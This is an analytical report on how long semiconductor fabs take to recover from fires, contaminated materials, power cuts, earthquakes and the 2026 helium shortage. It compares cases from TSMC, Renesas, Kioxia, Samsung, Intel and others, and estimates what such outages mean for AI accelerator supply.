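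SK Hynix, a South Korean company, had two fires at its Cheongju campus in less than two weeks. It is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI accelerator. Tsai (2026), in *Second fire in less than two weeks*, reported that the second fire, in June, disrupted operations and led the company to evacuate thousands of workers. It is unclear how much output was lost. Even when a fire does little damage, an evacuation can be expensive because some wafers may spoil while they wait.

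The slowest restart was at GlobalWafers' factory in Novara, Italy, which makes blank wafers for fabs rather than chips. A fire broke out on its 200-millimeter line on July 20, and the company announced a partial restart on September 14, as Chen (2026) reported in *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*. That was eight weeks after the fire, slightly ahead of the company's own schedule but nearly twice as long as Renesas took to restart. Making blank wafers takes far fewer steps than making chips, so a simpler process evidently does not guarantee a quick repair. The effect on fabs that buy the wafers depends largely on how many they have in stock and whether another supplier's wafers are already approved for their products.

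### Two severe older cases

A fire can also cut off much of an industry's supply. In September 2013, one broke out at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, which made roughly half of the company's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. SK Hynix restarted part of the plant within days, but restoring the rest took months, and memory prices rose sharply in the meantime.

A worse fire broke out in October 2020 at the Nobeoka fab of Asahi Kasei Microdevices, a Japanese maker of specialized chips for audio equipment and other electronics. It burned for more than three days, compared with less than five and a half hours for the Renesas fire. Asahi Kasei never restored the plant and turned to other manufacturers to produce its chips.

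For a fab like that, how soon another factory could make the same products matters more than how long repairs took. That depends on who has free capacity and how much work it takes to move a design to a different production line. Timing also made things worse for Asahi Kasei, which had to find new manufacturers just as the chip shortage was building. Whether to rebuild is also a commercial decision. An old plant with modest sales may not justify the expense of a new cleanroom and a full set of machines, while the owner of a fab that makes scarce and profitable chips would have good reason to rebuild, even if it took years.

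## What happens when bad materials, power cuts or earthquakes spoil wafers?

A bad batch of chemicals, a power cut or an earthquake usually leaves most of a fab's machines working, unlike a serious fire. The damage is mainly to partly processed wafers, and the size of the loss varies widely. In 2019, a 13-minute power cut at a Japanese flash memory complex wiped out about half a quarter's supply for one of its owners. In 2024, TSMC had all its machines running again within three days of Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years, and its revenue for the quarter exceeded its forecast.

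### How long does a bad material go unnoticed?

A fab with a contaminated chemical carries on working until somebody notices, and every wafer that has met the chemical by then is suspect. If each wafer meets it once, the number at stake is:

wafers at risk = output rate × time to detection

The example fab processes 100,000 wafers a month, or about 3,300 a day at each step, so ten days of undetected contamination would expose about 33,000 wafers. Finding the problem in five days would halve that number, while fast repairs, which mattered so much at Renesas, would make almost no difference to it.

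The formula underestimates how many wafers are exposed when the fab uses a material on several layers. If each wafer is treated with the material nine times, at even intervals over a three-month route, ten days of bad material is enough to expose all 300,000 wafers in the building. But exposed wafers are not always lost. If engineers spot a fault in the light-sensitive film before the next tool etches the pattern, they can often strip the film and print again. Other wafers may still yield some good chips.

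How quickly a fab detects a fault depends largely on where it takes measurements. Inspection between steps can reveal a fault within hours or days. Some faults show up only in electrical tests of the finished wafer. If the fault occurs at a step halfway through production, those tests come six weeks later, by which time the example fab would have exposed about 150,000 wafers to the fault.

### TSMC's bad photoresist

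TSMC discovered a contamination problem at Fab 14B in Taiwan on January 19, 2019. The cause was a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive film, from an outside supplier. TSMC (2019) reported that abnormal treatment of one component had left a foreign polymer in the photoresist. The contaminated batch affected wafers on the company's 12- and 16-nanometer processes. TSMC noticed the problem only when the wafers' yield, the share of their chips that work, fell below normal.

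TSMC underestimated the damage at first. Shilov (2019) reported on January 29, in *TSMC Chip Yields Hit By Bad Chemical Batch*, that the company still hoped to ship the affected wafers that quarter, with some delays, and expected no significant change to its results. On February 15, after assessing all the wafers, TSMC said the incident would reduce first-quarter revenue by about $550 million. It had decided to scrap more wafers than first planned to ensure the quality of those it delivered.

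That was about 7.5% of the revenue TSMC had forecast for the quarter, or nearly seven days of company-wide sales. It was also more than three times the estimated revenue loss from the 2018 malware outbreak, even though the photoresist had not stopped any tools. TSMC cut its forecast by only about $300 million, to between $7.0 billion and $7.1 billion, because it brought some production forward from the second quarter and demand picked up.

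TSMC expected to make up all the scrapped wafers in the second quarter, and estimated that the incident would lower its gross margin for the year by only 0.2 percentage points. Its fabs probably had spare capacity, since even before the incident TSMC had forecast first-quarter revenue more than a fifth below the previous quarter's.

The number of wafers TSMC scrapped is less certain. Press reports gave figures between 10,000 and 30,000, but Shilov (2019) pointed out in *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* that TSMC never confirmed them. The figures look too low, because even 30,000 wafers would have had to sell for more than $18,000 each to bring in $550 million, an implausibly high price for a process that was already several years old. The reports may date from before TSMC raised its estimate.

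### Contamination at two flash memory plants

Three years later, a contaminated material disrupted two plants at once. Kioxia, a Japanese company, and Western Digital, an American one, jointly make flash memory at Yokkaichi and Kitakami in Japan. These chips store data in phones and solid-state drives. Western Digital (2022) announced on February 9 that contamination at both sites would reduce its supply by at least 6.5 exabytes, or 6.5 billion gigabytes.

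Kioxia confirmed the problem the next day in its *Notice Regarding Production Status of Yokkaichi Plant and Kitakami Plant* (2022). It said that suspected contamination in late January had partly affected production of 3D flash, which stacks memory cells in layers. Kioxia did not expect the problem to affect shipments of its older, flat type of flash.

Western Digital's figure seems to have covered only its own share. Stice (2022), chief semiconductor analyst at the research firm Omdia, estimated the joint loss at 13.5 to 14 exabytes. That was about 21 days of output for the two companies, or 23% to 24% of their normal quarterly output, and 8% to 9% of the whole industry's quarterly output. Clarke reports in *Flash memory price to rise on Kioxia material contamination* that an analyst at the bank Wells Fargo put the total higher, at about 16 exabytes.

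Before the incident, the market researcher TrendForce had expected a slight oversupply of flash all year. Afterward it forecast that prices could rise by 5% to 10% in the second quarter. Stice was more cautious, because customers and manufacturers probably had stock that could absorb some of the loss.

Kioxia's *Notice Regarding Production Status Update of Yokkaichi Plant and Kitakami Plant* (2022) announced that the plants had returned to normal operations in late February. Tom's Hardware's *Almost a Month Later Contaminated WD, Kioxia NAND Fabs Resume Operations* described this as the end of a stoppage of nearly a month, but the plants may never have stopped completely, since Kioxia had described production as only partly affected. Kioxia also warned that shipments would suffer while the plants ramped back to full production, so "normal operations" was closer to a restart than to full capacity.

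Yokkaichi and Kitakami are hundreds of kilometers apart in Japan. Spreading production over several sites kept the damage from Episil-Precision's fire small, but it does not help when all the sites use the same bad material.

### Thirteen minutes without power

Yokkaichi had already had a worse accident on June 15, 2019, when the complex lost power for 13 minutes. The cut affected all five of its fabs and a research center, which together accounted for about 35% of the world's flash memory revenue. Two weeks later, Shilov (2019) reported in *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage* that production was still partly halted and that the owners expected to resume fully only in mid-July.

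A tool that loses power partway through a step may ruin the wafer inside it. A power cut can also disrupt the air handling and the supply of gases and pure water. Western Digital said the Yokkaichi outage affected the wafers in process, the buildings' facilities and the production equipment.

Western Digital put its loss at about 6 exabytes, which Shilov estimated was around half its quarterly supply. That would be about 45 days of output, but the disruption was due to last only a month and never stopped the whole site. At least two weeks' worth of the loss must therefore have come from something other than idle machines, probably spoiled wafers. Toshiba Memory, as Kioxia was then called, did not publish its loss, which some outside estimates put as high as 9 exabytes.

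Western Digital lost almost as many exabytes of flash storage in the 2022 contamination as in the 2019 power cut, but chips had become much denser by 2022, so the same amount of storage took fewer wafers. Western Digital and its partner lost about 25% of one quarter's output in the contamination, which was therefore probably only half as serious for Western Digital as the power cut.

Recovery from a power cut can take less than a month. Toshiba's fab in Iwate, also in Japan, lost power during an inspection on September 11, 2022. By the next day, some lines were running again and the company had found no significant damage to its equipment, but it was still checking the unfinished wafers. Toshiba's *Impact of Power Outage on Operations at Japan Semiconductor’s Iwate Operations* (2022) gave September 17 as the expected date for full production, six days after the cut.

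### The Texas winter storm of 2021

In February 2021, a snowstorm and severe cold knocked out power and water across Texas. The state ordered chipmakers to halt their plants, and Samsung Electronics had to shut its fab in Austin. Samsung executive Han Seung-hoon told investors that the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers and cost the company 300 to 400 billion won (The Korea Times, 2021). The trade publication DCD converted that to $270 million to $360 million.

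Accounts of how long Samsung took to recover differ, mostly because they measure different things. ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* describes a four-week shutdown. DCD reported that the fab took more than a month to return to full capacity. According to the Korea Times, the fab reached 90% of its production level on March 31, about six weeks after the storm, and Samsung considered it fully normal again at the end of April.

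Han said that the authorities had announced the power and water cuts beforehand, which gave Samsung time to prepare, and he thought the company had recovered sooner than expected as a result. With advance notice, a fab can finish the steps under way and move wafers to points where they can wait safely, as Tower's staff did in 2020, though Samsung evidently could not save everything.

Samsung's figures also suggest that press counts of the wafers affected by TSMC's photoresist problem were too low. They work out at roughly $3,800 to $5,100 per affected wafer. If TSMC's wafers were worth about the same, $550 million would correspond to roughly 110,000 to 145,000 wafers, several times the press counts. The comparison is crude, because the two companies made different chips and Samsung's figure may measure costs rather than lost sales. Still, only a very large error would bring the number down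 to 30,000.

NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, has two fabs in Austin, and both shut down completely on February 15. The utilities came back and the cleanrooms became safe to enter twelve days later, on February 27. It took about as long again to resume initial operations, which NXP (2021) announced on March 11.

During that second period, NXP's staff were repairing storm damage and recalibrating equipment. Each of the two factories had just under 1,000 machines, and NXP said staff had to power up and test every one, as well as inspect all the wafers in the cleanrooms. They could not begin the tests until they had checked that the building's systems were safe, and those safety checks were still going on in mid-March.

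### The 2025 stop at TSMC Arizona

In September 2025, a power failure at another company's plant reportedly interrupted the supply of industrial gases to TSMC's fab in Arizona, shutting it down for at least a few hours. Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped* broke the story, relying on unnamed sources, who also said that TSMC had scrapped thousands of wafers.

A TSMC representative told Tom's Hardware, for *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*, that a supplier had lost power, but did not confirm any losses. Reports of halted production and scrapped wafers still rest on Culpium's sources.

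Profit at the Arizona business also fell by 99% that quarter, to $1.4 million, and Culpium suggested that the outage might have contributed. TSMC instead cited the cost of starting construction on the site's next phase. A new fab has thin margins, and its profit can swing widely for many reasons, so the fall is poor evidence for either explanation.

If the reports are right, the Arizona fab lost production without losing its own electricity. Its backup generators power only its own equipment. Culpium's sources expected a negligible effect on customers, partly because the fab was still small and TSMC had already made many of the same products in Taiwan.

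### Did the 2026 helium shortage cost any chips?

The 2026 helium shortage apparently didn't disrupt chip production, or at least not enough to notice. The war with Iran cut off about 30% of the world's helium after Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's gas plants and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Fabs use helium to cool wafers, among other things, and have no affordable substitute. Taiwan looked especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

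Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect Update*, found still no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production ten weeks into the war. TSMC was recovering 80% to 90% of the helium it used and had large inventories. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the extra costs to take about half a percentage point off its margin each quarter for the rest of the year.

By late June, spot helium prices had more than doubled, but TSMC expected no significant impact, and the large European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics said their production was unaffected. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, attribute this to long-term contracts, varied suppliers and stocks of gas. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a Moody's analyst they interviewed, said underground caverns held more helium than the chip industry used in a year.

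He also pointed out that chipmakers could outbid almost everyone else. Helium costs a fab very little compared with the value of the wafers it protects. Chipmakers use only about a quarter of the world's helium, so the remaining 70% of supply was nearly three times what they needed. For them to receive their full amount once stocks ran out, all other users together would have had to cut back by about 40%, which would be painful for hospitals and laboratories.

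Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions to production by the end of July, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). They did so by turning to the United States, which had become the three countries' leading source of helium and other noble gases, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026), published earlier that month. But they had replaced one dominant supplier with another, which could cause trouble in a different crisis.

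The shortage had not ended by the fall. Russia had restricted its own exports in April, and in October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), published on November 6, the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any plant shutting down. The article also reports that one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, had restricted deliveries.

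Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which have an incentive to reassure customers, and a small fab could have lost some output without anyone reporting it. A serious loss at a large chipmaker would be much harder to hide for eight months. The shortage also developed slowly enough for buyers to find other sources, whereas a fab whose gas supply stops within minutes has only the gas it stores on site.

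### Two earthquakes in Taiwan

The magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 3, 2024, shook TSMC's northern fabs at level 5 and those farther south at level 4, on a Taiwanese scale that goes up to 7. TSMC (2024) reported that it had recovered more than 70% of its tools within ten hours, and more than 80% at newer fabs. All the tools were working by the end of the third day. The fabs had no power cuts or structural damage, and their most critical machines, including the extreme-ultraviolet lithography tools that print the finest patterns, were unharmed.

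If progress was steady between those points, TSMC lost only about 16 hours of full output to idle tools. The real loss was probably somewhat higher, because a few missing tools can hold up a whole line, as they did at Renesas. TSMC also had to scrap an unspecified number of wafers. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said on the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) that scrapped wafers and materials accounted for most of the expected half-point reduction in gross margin.

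TSMC estimated its loss from the earthquake at NT$3 billion (about $93 million) after insurance. It expected to make up most of the missing production within the quarter, and forecast revenue of $19.6 billion to $20.4 billion. In July, TSMC (2024) reported revenue of $20.82 billion for the quarter. Strong demand for AI chips probably helped, so the figure doesn't prove that every lost wafer had been replaced, but the earthquake clearly did not reduce sales by much.

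A smaller earthquake then did more damage. It struck southern Taiwan just after midnight on January 21, 2025, with a magnitude of 6.4, releasing about one-sixteenth as much energy as the earlier one. TSMC (2025) booked a loss of NT$5.3 billion after insurance, or $161 million at the exchange rate used in Reuters' *TSMC sees Q1 revenue near lower end of guidance* (2025).

A fab's losses depend on how strongly the ground shakes at its site, which an earthquake's magnitude doesn't measure. This time the epicenter was in Chiayi, near TSMC's southern fabs, and the shaking there was above level 4, according to TrendForce's *Initial Assessment Shows Minimal Impact on Taiwan’s Tainan Wafer Fabs* (2025). Staff evacuated and shut down equipment for inspection. TrendForce had no reports of damage to critical tools, but the shaking had left debris inside the furnaces. Several strong aftershocks followed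 over the Lunar New Year holiday, and TSMC blamed them for some of the scrapped wafers.

Production was largely back to normal by January 23, according to Taiwanese press reports summarized by TrendForce (2025), although the reports were less definite about one older fab. They also put the number of damaged wafers at 25,000 to 30,000. SemiMedia's *TSMC reports up to 20,000 wafers may be scrapped due to earthquake* (2025) gave a lower figure of up to 20,000 and attributed it to the company. TSMC's own statement mentions only "a certain number of wafers," so both counts are unconfirmed. The booked loss can't show which is right, because it excludes what insurers paid.

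The 2024 earthquake cost TSMC a little less than it normally spent on one day of production, and the 2025 earthquake cost about a day and a half's worth. The bad photoresist of 2019 cost nearly two and a half days' worth, although it affected only one fab and TSMC was much smaller then. The earthquakes' total cost was higher, because these figures leave out the part that insurance covered.

In February 2025, TSMC warned that first-quarter revenue would be near the bottom of its forecast range of $25.0 billion to $25.8 billion. insideHPC's *TSMC Reports Q1 YoY Revenue Growth of 42%* (2025) reported revenue of $25.53 billion, slightly above the middle of that range. Huang said on TSMC's *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company had recovered much of the lost production.

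Only ten weeks of the quarter remained after the earthquake, too little time to start again with blank wafers. TSMC probably hurried other wafers through the line, as it may have done after the malware outbreak.

Three days is an impressive recovery, and other fabs should not count on matching it. Earthquakes off the Japanese island of Kyushu on January 22, 2022, stopped Toshiba's fab in Oita for much longer. According to Toshiba's *Impact of Earthquakes in the Kyushu Area* (2022), the fab began feeding wafers into the line again on February 14 and returned to its earlier level of production on February 28. That was 37 days after the earthquakes, but sooner than the company had estimated.

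### How fabs limit the losses

After the photoresist incident, TSMC tightened its control of incoming materials and stepped up inspection of wafers between steps. Checks on arrival can keep a bad batch out of the fab. Inspection between steps catches problems that appear only in use, and finding them sooner means fewer wafers are at risk. Suppliers can also help by sharing data about how they made each batch. Clarke mentions Athinia, a joint venture for this purpose between the German materials company Merck and the software company Palantir.

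Fabs can also avoid relying on a single batch. If the example fab split its production equally between two batches of a chemical and one was bad, ten days of undetected contamination would expose about 17,000 wafers instead of 33,000. Testing each new batch on a small number of wafers first would reduce the risk further, but it would cause some delay and give engineers more work.

A second supplier is most useful when the first can't deliver, as in the helium shortage. The fab has to prepare for this by qualifying each supplier's material before using it in production. Storage and recycling also make a fab's gas supply last longer when a delivery fails, and unlike a new supplier, they are already on site.

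Backup power is standard in fabs, but it has limits. Generators take a moment to start, so sensitive equipment also needs batteries or a similar source to bridge the gap, and protecting an entire fab is expensive. TSMC acknowledges in its 2024 annual report that outages and voltage dips have occasionally interrupted its operations. A fab's suppliers also need reliable power.

TSMC says it anchors its tools against earthquakes, isolates equipment from the shaking, and prepares in advance to salvage machines and restart production. It has built these improvements into its newer fabs, which may be why those fabs had recovered a larger share of their tools than the company as a whole ten hours after the 2024 earthquake. Location may also explain part of the difference, since some of the newer fabs are in the south, where the shaking was weaker that day.

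## What do the incidents together show about recovery time?

Fabs whose machines stayed intact usually recovered within days, while fabs that lost machines to a fire needed months. Spoiled wafers can reduce output by up to about six weeks' worth, and a fab can lose wafers without stopping. Whether customers notice depends on how much spare capacity the fab has and how many finished chips are in stock.

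The table counts restart and full capacity from the day of the incident. A blank cell means that nobody published a usable figure.

| Incident | Cause | Damage | Restart | Full capacity | Output lost | Made up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2018 | Malware | Tools idle | About 1 day at some fabs | 3 days | About 2 days of company sales | Three-quarters within the quarter |
| Tower, 2020 | Cyberattack | Tools idle | Under 1 week | | 8–12 days of wafer starts | |
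| TSMC, 2024 | Earthquake | Some wafers scrapped | 10 hours for 70% of tools | 3 days | | Mostly, within the quarter (forecast) |
| Toshiba Oita, 2022 | Earthquake | Line stopped | 23 days | 37 days | | |
| Samsung Austin, 2021 | Winter storm | 71,000 wafers affected | | About 10 weeks | | |
| NXP Austin, 2021 | Winter storm | Storm damage, machines needing tests | 24 days | | | |
| TSMC, 2019 | Bad photoresist | Wafers spoiled | No stop | No stop | About 7 days of company sales | In the next quarter (forecast) |
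| Kioxia and Western Digital, 2022 | Contaminated material | Wafers spoiled | About 1 month | | About 21 days (estimate) | |
| Yokkaichi, 2019 | Power cut | Wafers, facilities and tools affected | | About 1 month (forecast) | About 45 days for Western Digital (estimate) | |
| Intel Fab 28, 2026 | Explosion | Some wafers in doubt | About 17 days (forecast) | | About $600 million of sales | Not within two quarters (forecast) |
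| Renesas, 2021 | Fire | 23 machines, cleanroom, wafers | 29 days | 97 days | About 65–75 days | About a third of one quarter's lost sales |
| SK Hynix Wuxi, 2013 | Fire | Part of the plant | Days | Months | | |
| Asahi Kasei, 2020 | Fire | Fab beyond repair | Never | Never | All | Partly, by other manufacturers |

### Does the kind of damage predict the recovery?

The cause of an outage is a poor predictor of its length. TSMC had every tool working three days after the 2024 earthquake, while Toshiba's Oita fab needed 37 days after a different earthquake. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut Renesas' main plant for three months, according to BloombergQuint. That was about three times as long as the shutdown after the 2021 fire.

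The kind of damage predicts recovery time better, but the rule that fabs with intact machines recover within days has two large exceptions, both from the Texas storm. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' US Austin Plant Resumes Normal Operations After 6-Week Shutdown* reports that Samsung halted its fab on February 16 and immediately dispatched about 300 employees. Six weeks later, the fab was still approaching its earlier level. ChannelNews called it Samsung's largest plant shutdown ever, even though the company knew the power cut was coming.

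At NXP, the utilities were out for twelve days, and staff then had to test nearly 2,000 machines. TSMC's fabs had no power cuts in the 2024 earthquake. A fab can probably recover in days only if its machines survive and its building keeps its power, water and clean air. Otherwise, requalifying the machines alone can take weeks.

Losses from spoiled wafers are limited to one cycle time of output, or three to five months for the most advanced chips, unless nobody notices the fault until the chips have left the fab. None of the incidents came close to that limit. Even the 45 days at Yokkaichi include some time when the machines weren't running.

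There is less evidence that recovery takes months when machines are destroyed. Only Renesas published a detailed timeline, and its fire damaged just 4% of the building's machines. Intel's stop lasted two weeks, but Intel has not said whether the blast damaged any production machines, so this outage may belong with those that mainly put wafers at risk rather than being an exception.

### Why spare capacity decides whether lost output comes back

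A fab can make up lost output only by running faster than it did before the stop. If it normally runs at a share u of its full capacity, then after a complete stop it needs this long at full capacity to catch up:

catch-up time = length of stop × u/(1 − u)

A fab running at 80% of capacity takes eight weeks to make up the production lost in a two-week stop. At 95% it takes 38 weeks, and at 100% it never catches up unless its owner adds machines. These times depend on the ratio of used to spare capacity, which also appears in Kingman's formula for queues, so the busy fabs that already have long waits are also the slowest to make up a loss. Actual recovery would take longer than calculated here, because queues grow as a fab approaches full capacity.

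TSMC had plenty of spare capacity when it scrapped the wafers with bad photoresist. It told investors that its revenue fell 24.5% in the first quarter of 2019, from $9.40 billion to about $7.1 billion. Weak demand caused most of the drop, since TSMC (2019) put the net effect of the photoresist at about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. The scrapped wafers were worth $550 million, or about a quarter of the drop. Revenue is only a rough proxy for utilization, but TSMC tied its first promise of replacements to how busy the affected lines at Fab 14B were, the Taiwanese news site cnyes reported.

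TSMC (2019) then announced second-quarter revenue of $7.75 billion, above its forecast and about $650 million more than in the first quarter. That is consistent with TSMC having replaced the wafers on schedule, though demand was also recovering. Sales were still well below their level at the end of 2018, so the replacements probably didn't displace many other orders.

By contrast, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, described supply as "literally hand-to-mouth" in January 2026, nine months before the explosion (Owens, 2026). Intel had been moving production from consumer chips to server chips since the third quarter of 2025, but according to TrendForce the additional server wafers had still not come out of the fab.

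Demand then grew faster than supply. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that Intel's data center revenue rose 78% in a year, and that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called raising the supply of server processors an immediate priority. Tencent News's *英特尔暴跌！Q4指引远逊预期，以色列工厂爆炸，PC需求疲软，AI芯片供应受限* (2026) reports that Tan also said the business would have done better without the Fab 28 stoppage and shortages of some materials.

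TSMC expected to recover its 2019 loss in the following quarter, while Intel expected a second loss as large as the first. The long cycle time alone could explain some of Intel's second loss, but not why Intel forecast no catch-up to offset it.

Today's AI chip supply looks much more like Intel's case. Chipmakers seldom publish utilization for individual production lines, so the evidence comes mainly from signs of scarcity. AI services are driving demand for Intel's server processors as well as for AI accelerators. 腾讯新闻 reports that demand for AI servers has also left Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the main makers of DRAM memory, short of supply.

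An accelerator needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and whichever is scarcest limits how many accelerators companies can build. Losing output of the scarcest one therefore reduces accelerator production, while the industry may be able to absorb a loss of either of the others.

The earthquakes that hit TSMC in 2024 and 2025 are the best evidence against this pessimistic reading. Demand for AI chips was already strong, yet TSMC recovered much of the lost production within the quarter both times. However, it had restored its machines within days. AI chip supply can probably absorb the loss of a few days' output, especially if the fab can speed up the most urgent wafers, but seems unlikely to absorb the loss of several weeks' output.

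### How stock can hide an outage

Operations researchers have two measures for comparing an outage with the stock available to cover it. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, applied them to the carmaker Ford:

- Time to recover is how long a supplier or factory takes to return to full function after a disruption.
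- Time to survive is the longest the whole supply chain can carry on without any loss of performance while that supplier or factory is out.

If the time to survive is longer than the time to recover, customers notice nothing. Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, reports that a resilient supply chain should meet this condition at every facility. SCDigest explains that if another plant can add a shift and supply the same parts within a few weeks, those weeks count as the time to recover. Spare capacity at another plant can therefore shorten an outage for customers even if repairs take just as long.

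Of the 4,534 supplier sites and Ford plants in one analysis, 2,773 could have been out of operation for their full recovery time without reducing Ford's vehicle sales. Failures at another 408 would have had a very high impact. Some of the largest risks came from parts on which Ford spent relatively little, and a cheap chip can easily be such a part.

When the Renesas fire broke out, the company had about ¥2 billion of finished chips from the building, which normally made ¥13 billion worth a month, so its own stock would have lasted about five days. Distributors held roughly another month's worth, bringing the time to survive to about 35 days.

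Renesas restarted the fab after 29 days, just within its customers' time to survive, but in July it forecast that shipments would not be fully back to normal until about day 150. For customers, the time to recover was therefore about four times the time to survive.

The comparison somewhat overstates the shortage, because some chips were still arriving during most of those 150 days. A month's stock lasts two months if only half the supply is missing. Customers and distributors had stock equal to about 35 days of production. To cover the total shortfall, they would have needed about 50 days' worth based on Renesas' sales figures, or up to 75 based on the estimate in the table.

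Toyota had planned for a loss of that size. After the 2011 disaster, it required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, according to Shirouzu's *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*. Fortune (2022) reports that Toyota's American production lines ran at close to 90% of capacity through June 2021, while General Motors had cut 278,000 vehicles from production by May.

That comparison supports holding stock, but it is weak evidence about the effects of the fire itself, because GM was already short of chips in January. Toyota also had to plan production cuts after the fire. Its suppliers had probably used up some of their stock by then, and a stock of one chip can't make up for a shortage of a different one. Renesas warned that even after total shipments returned to normal, individual products might recover at different times.

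Intel met strong demand in late 2025 partly by selling from inventory, and that buffer was gone by the start of 2026. If Intel had not rebuilt its inventory by October, when Fab 28 stopped, its time to survive was close to zero for its scarcest processors, and even a two-week stop would have cost it sales.

### How far can the record be trusted?

Companies have a lot of freedom in what they disclose. Renesas (2021) explained in May that Tokyo Stock Exchange rules required it to report the cost of the fire because the expected loss exceeded 30% of the previous year's profit. A large chipmaker could lose a week's output at one fab and stay far below that threshold. The 2025 stop at TSMC Arizona became public only because unnamed sources talked to Culpium. Many smaller outages have probably gone unreported, so the table likely makes the typical fab outage look worse than it is.

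Early estimates can also be badly wrong, as was TSMC's first estimate after the photoresist problem. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers may be too optimistic about their own recovery times, and Renesas missed several of its dates. But Toshiba's Oita fab and Samsung both recovered sooner than expected, so the forecasts in the table could be wrong in either direction.

Recovery times after accidents probably understate how long a fab would stay shut after deliberate damage. The location and severity of an accident are matters of chance, whereas a saboteur who wanted a long outage would try to cause damage that kept the fab shut for as long as possible.

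Most of the damaged fabs also had the industry's help largely to themselves. Renesas had help from many other companies and still waited ten weeks for its last machine. If several fabs were badly damaged at once, they would have to compete for the same engineers, replacement tools and help from other factories. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that when one supplier fails several customers at the same time, the backup suppliers become congested too.

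The Texas storm may be a small example of this, since it closed several fabs together and they recovered slowly, but the long loss of power and water could explain the slow recoveries just as well. None of the incidents in the table involved the loss of an entire leading-edge site, so a recovery could take longer than the 97 days at Renesas.

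## How quickly could lost AI chip production be replaced?

A repairable fab usually returns to full output within months. Building a replacement from scratch takes three to five years, according to TSMC's figures, though a company with other fabs already under construction could probably replace the lost output sooner. The effect on AI accelerator supply also depends on how much work other factories can take over, and in late 2026 they have little spare capacity.

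### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator combines parts from two kinds of fab. A contract chipmaker such as TSMC makes the processor on one of its most advanced processes, and a memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging then joins the two. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer called an interposer. According to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, the processor and its memory exchange several terabytes of data a second, and only the interposer's fine wiring can carry that much.

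Each stage has few suppliers. For processors, *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) puts Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity at over 90%, and gives a similar figure for the share of TSMC's own capacity that is in Taiwan.

Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Samsung may have since overtaken SK Hynix. The research firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, as 권 reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

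Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two companies were almost level in the second quarter, whereas the other figures for that quarter put SK Hynix far ahead. Bernstein's numbers are rough because it worked from South Korean export statistics, but either way the two South Korean companies supply most of the world's HBM.

TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts the company's capacity for CoWoS packaging at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with 260,000 planned by 2028. Morgan Stanley estimated 2026 demand at about 1.38 million wafers, or 115,000 a month, with more than half from Nvidia. It forecast demand of 2.68 million wafers for 2027, or about 223,000 a month. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) cites market rumors that TSMC's output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month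 that year, so packaging will probably remain in short supply.

It is unclear which stage limits accelerator production most. In April 2026, an analyst on TSMC's earnings call said that customers were naming wafers as their biggest constraint. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that by September, TSMC's two newest processes and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply. A loss at any of these stages would therefore soon reduce the number of finished accelerators.

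The stages also depend on each other. TSMC lists HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of some memory stacks, among the products made on its 3-nanometer process, so losing processor capacity could also delay memory production.

### Repairing a fab or starting again

If a fab is destroyed, the company has to replace the building and its machines, whereas after an outage it can restart the same building with mostly the same machines. Wei said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production.

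If the example fab, which makes 100,000 wafers a month, had an outage like the one at Renesas and lost 51 days of output, it would make about 170,000 fewer wafers. If its owner had to rebuild it on Wei's schedule, and output rose steadily during the ramp, the loss would be between 3 million and 4.8 million wafers, roughly 18 to 28 times as many.

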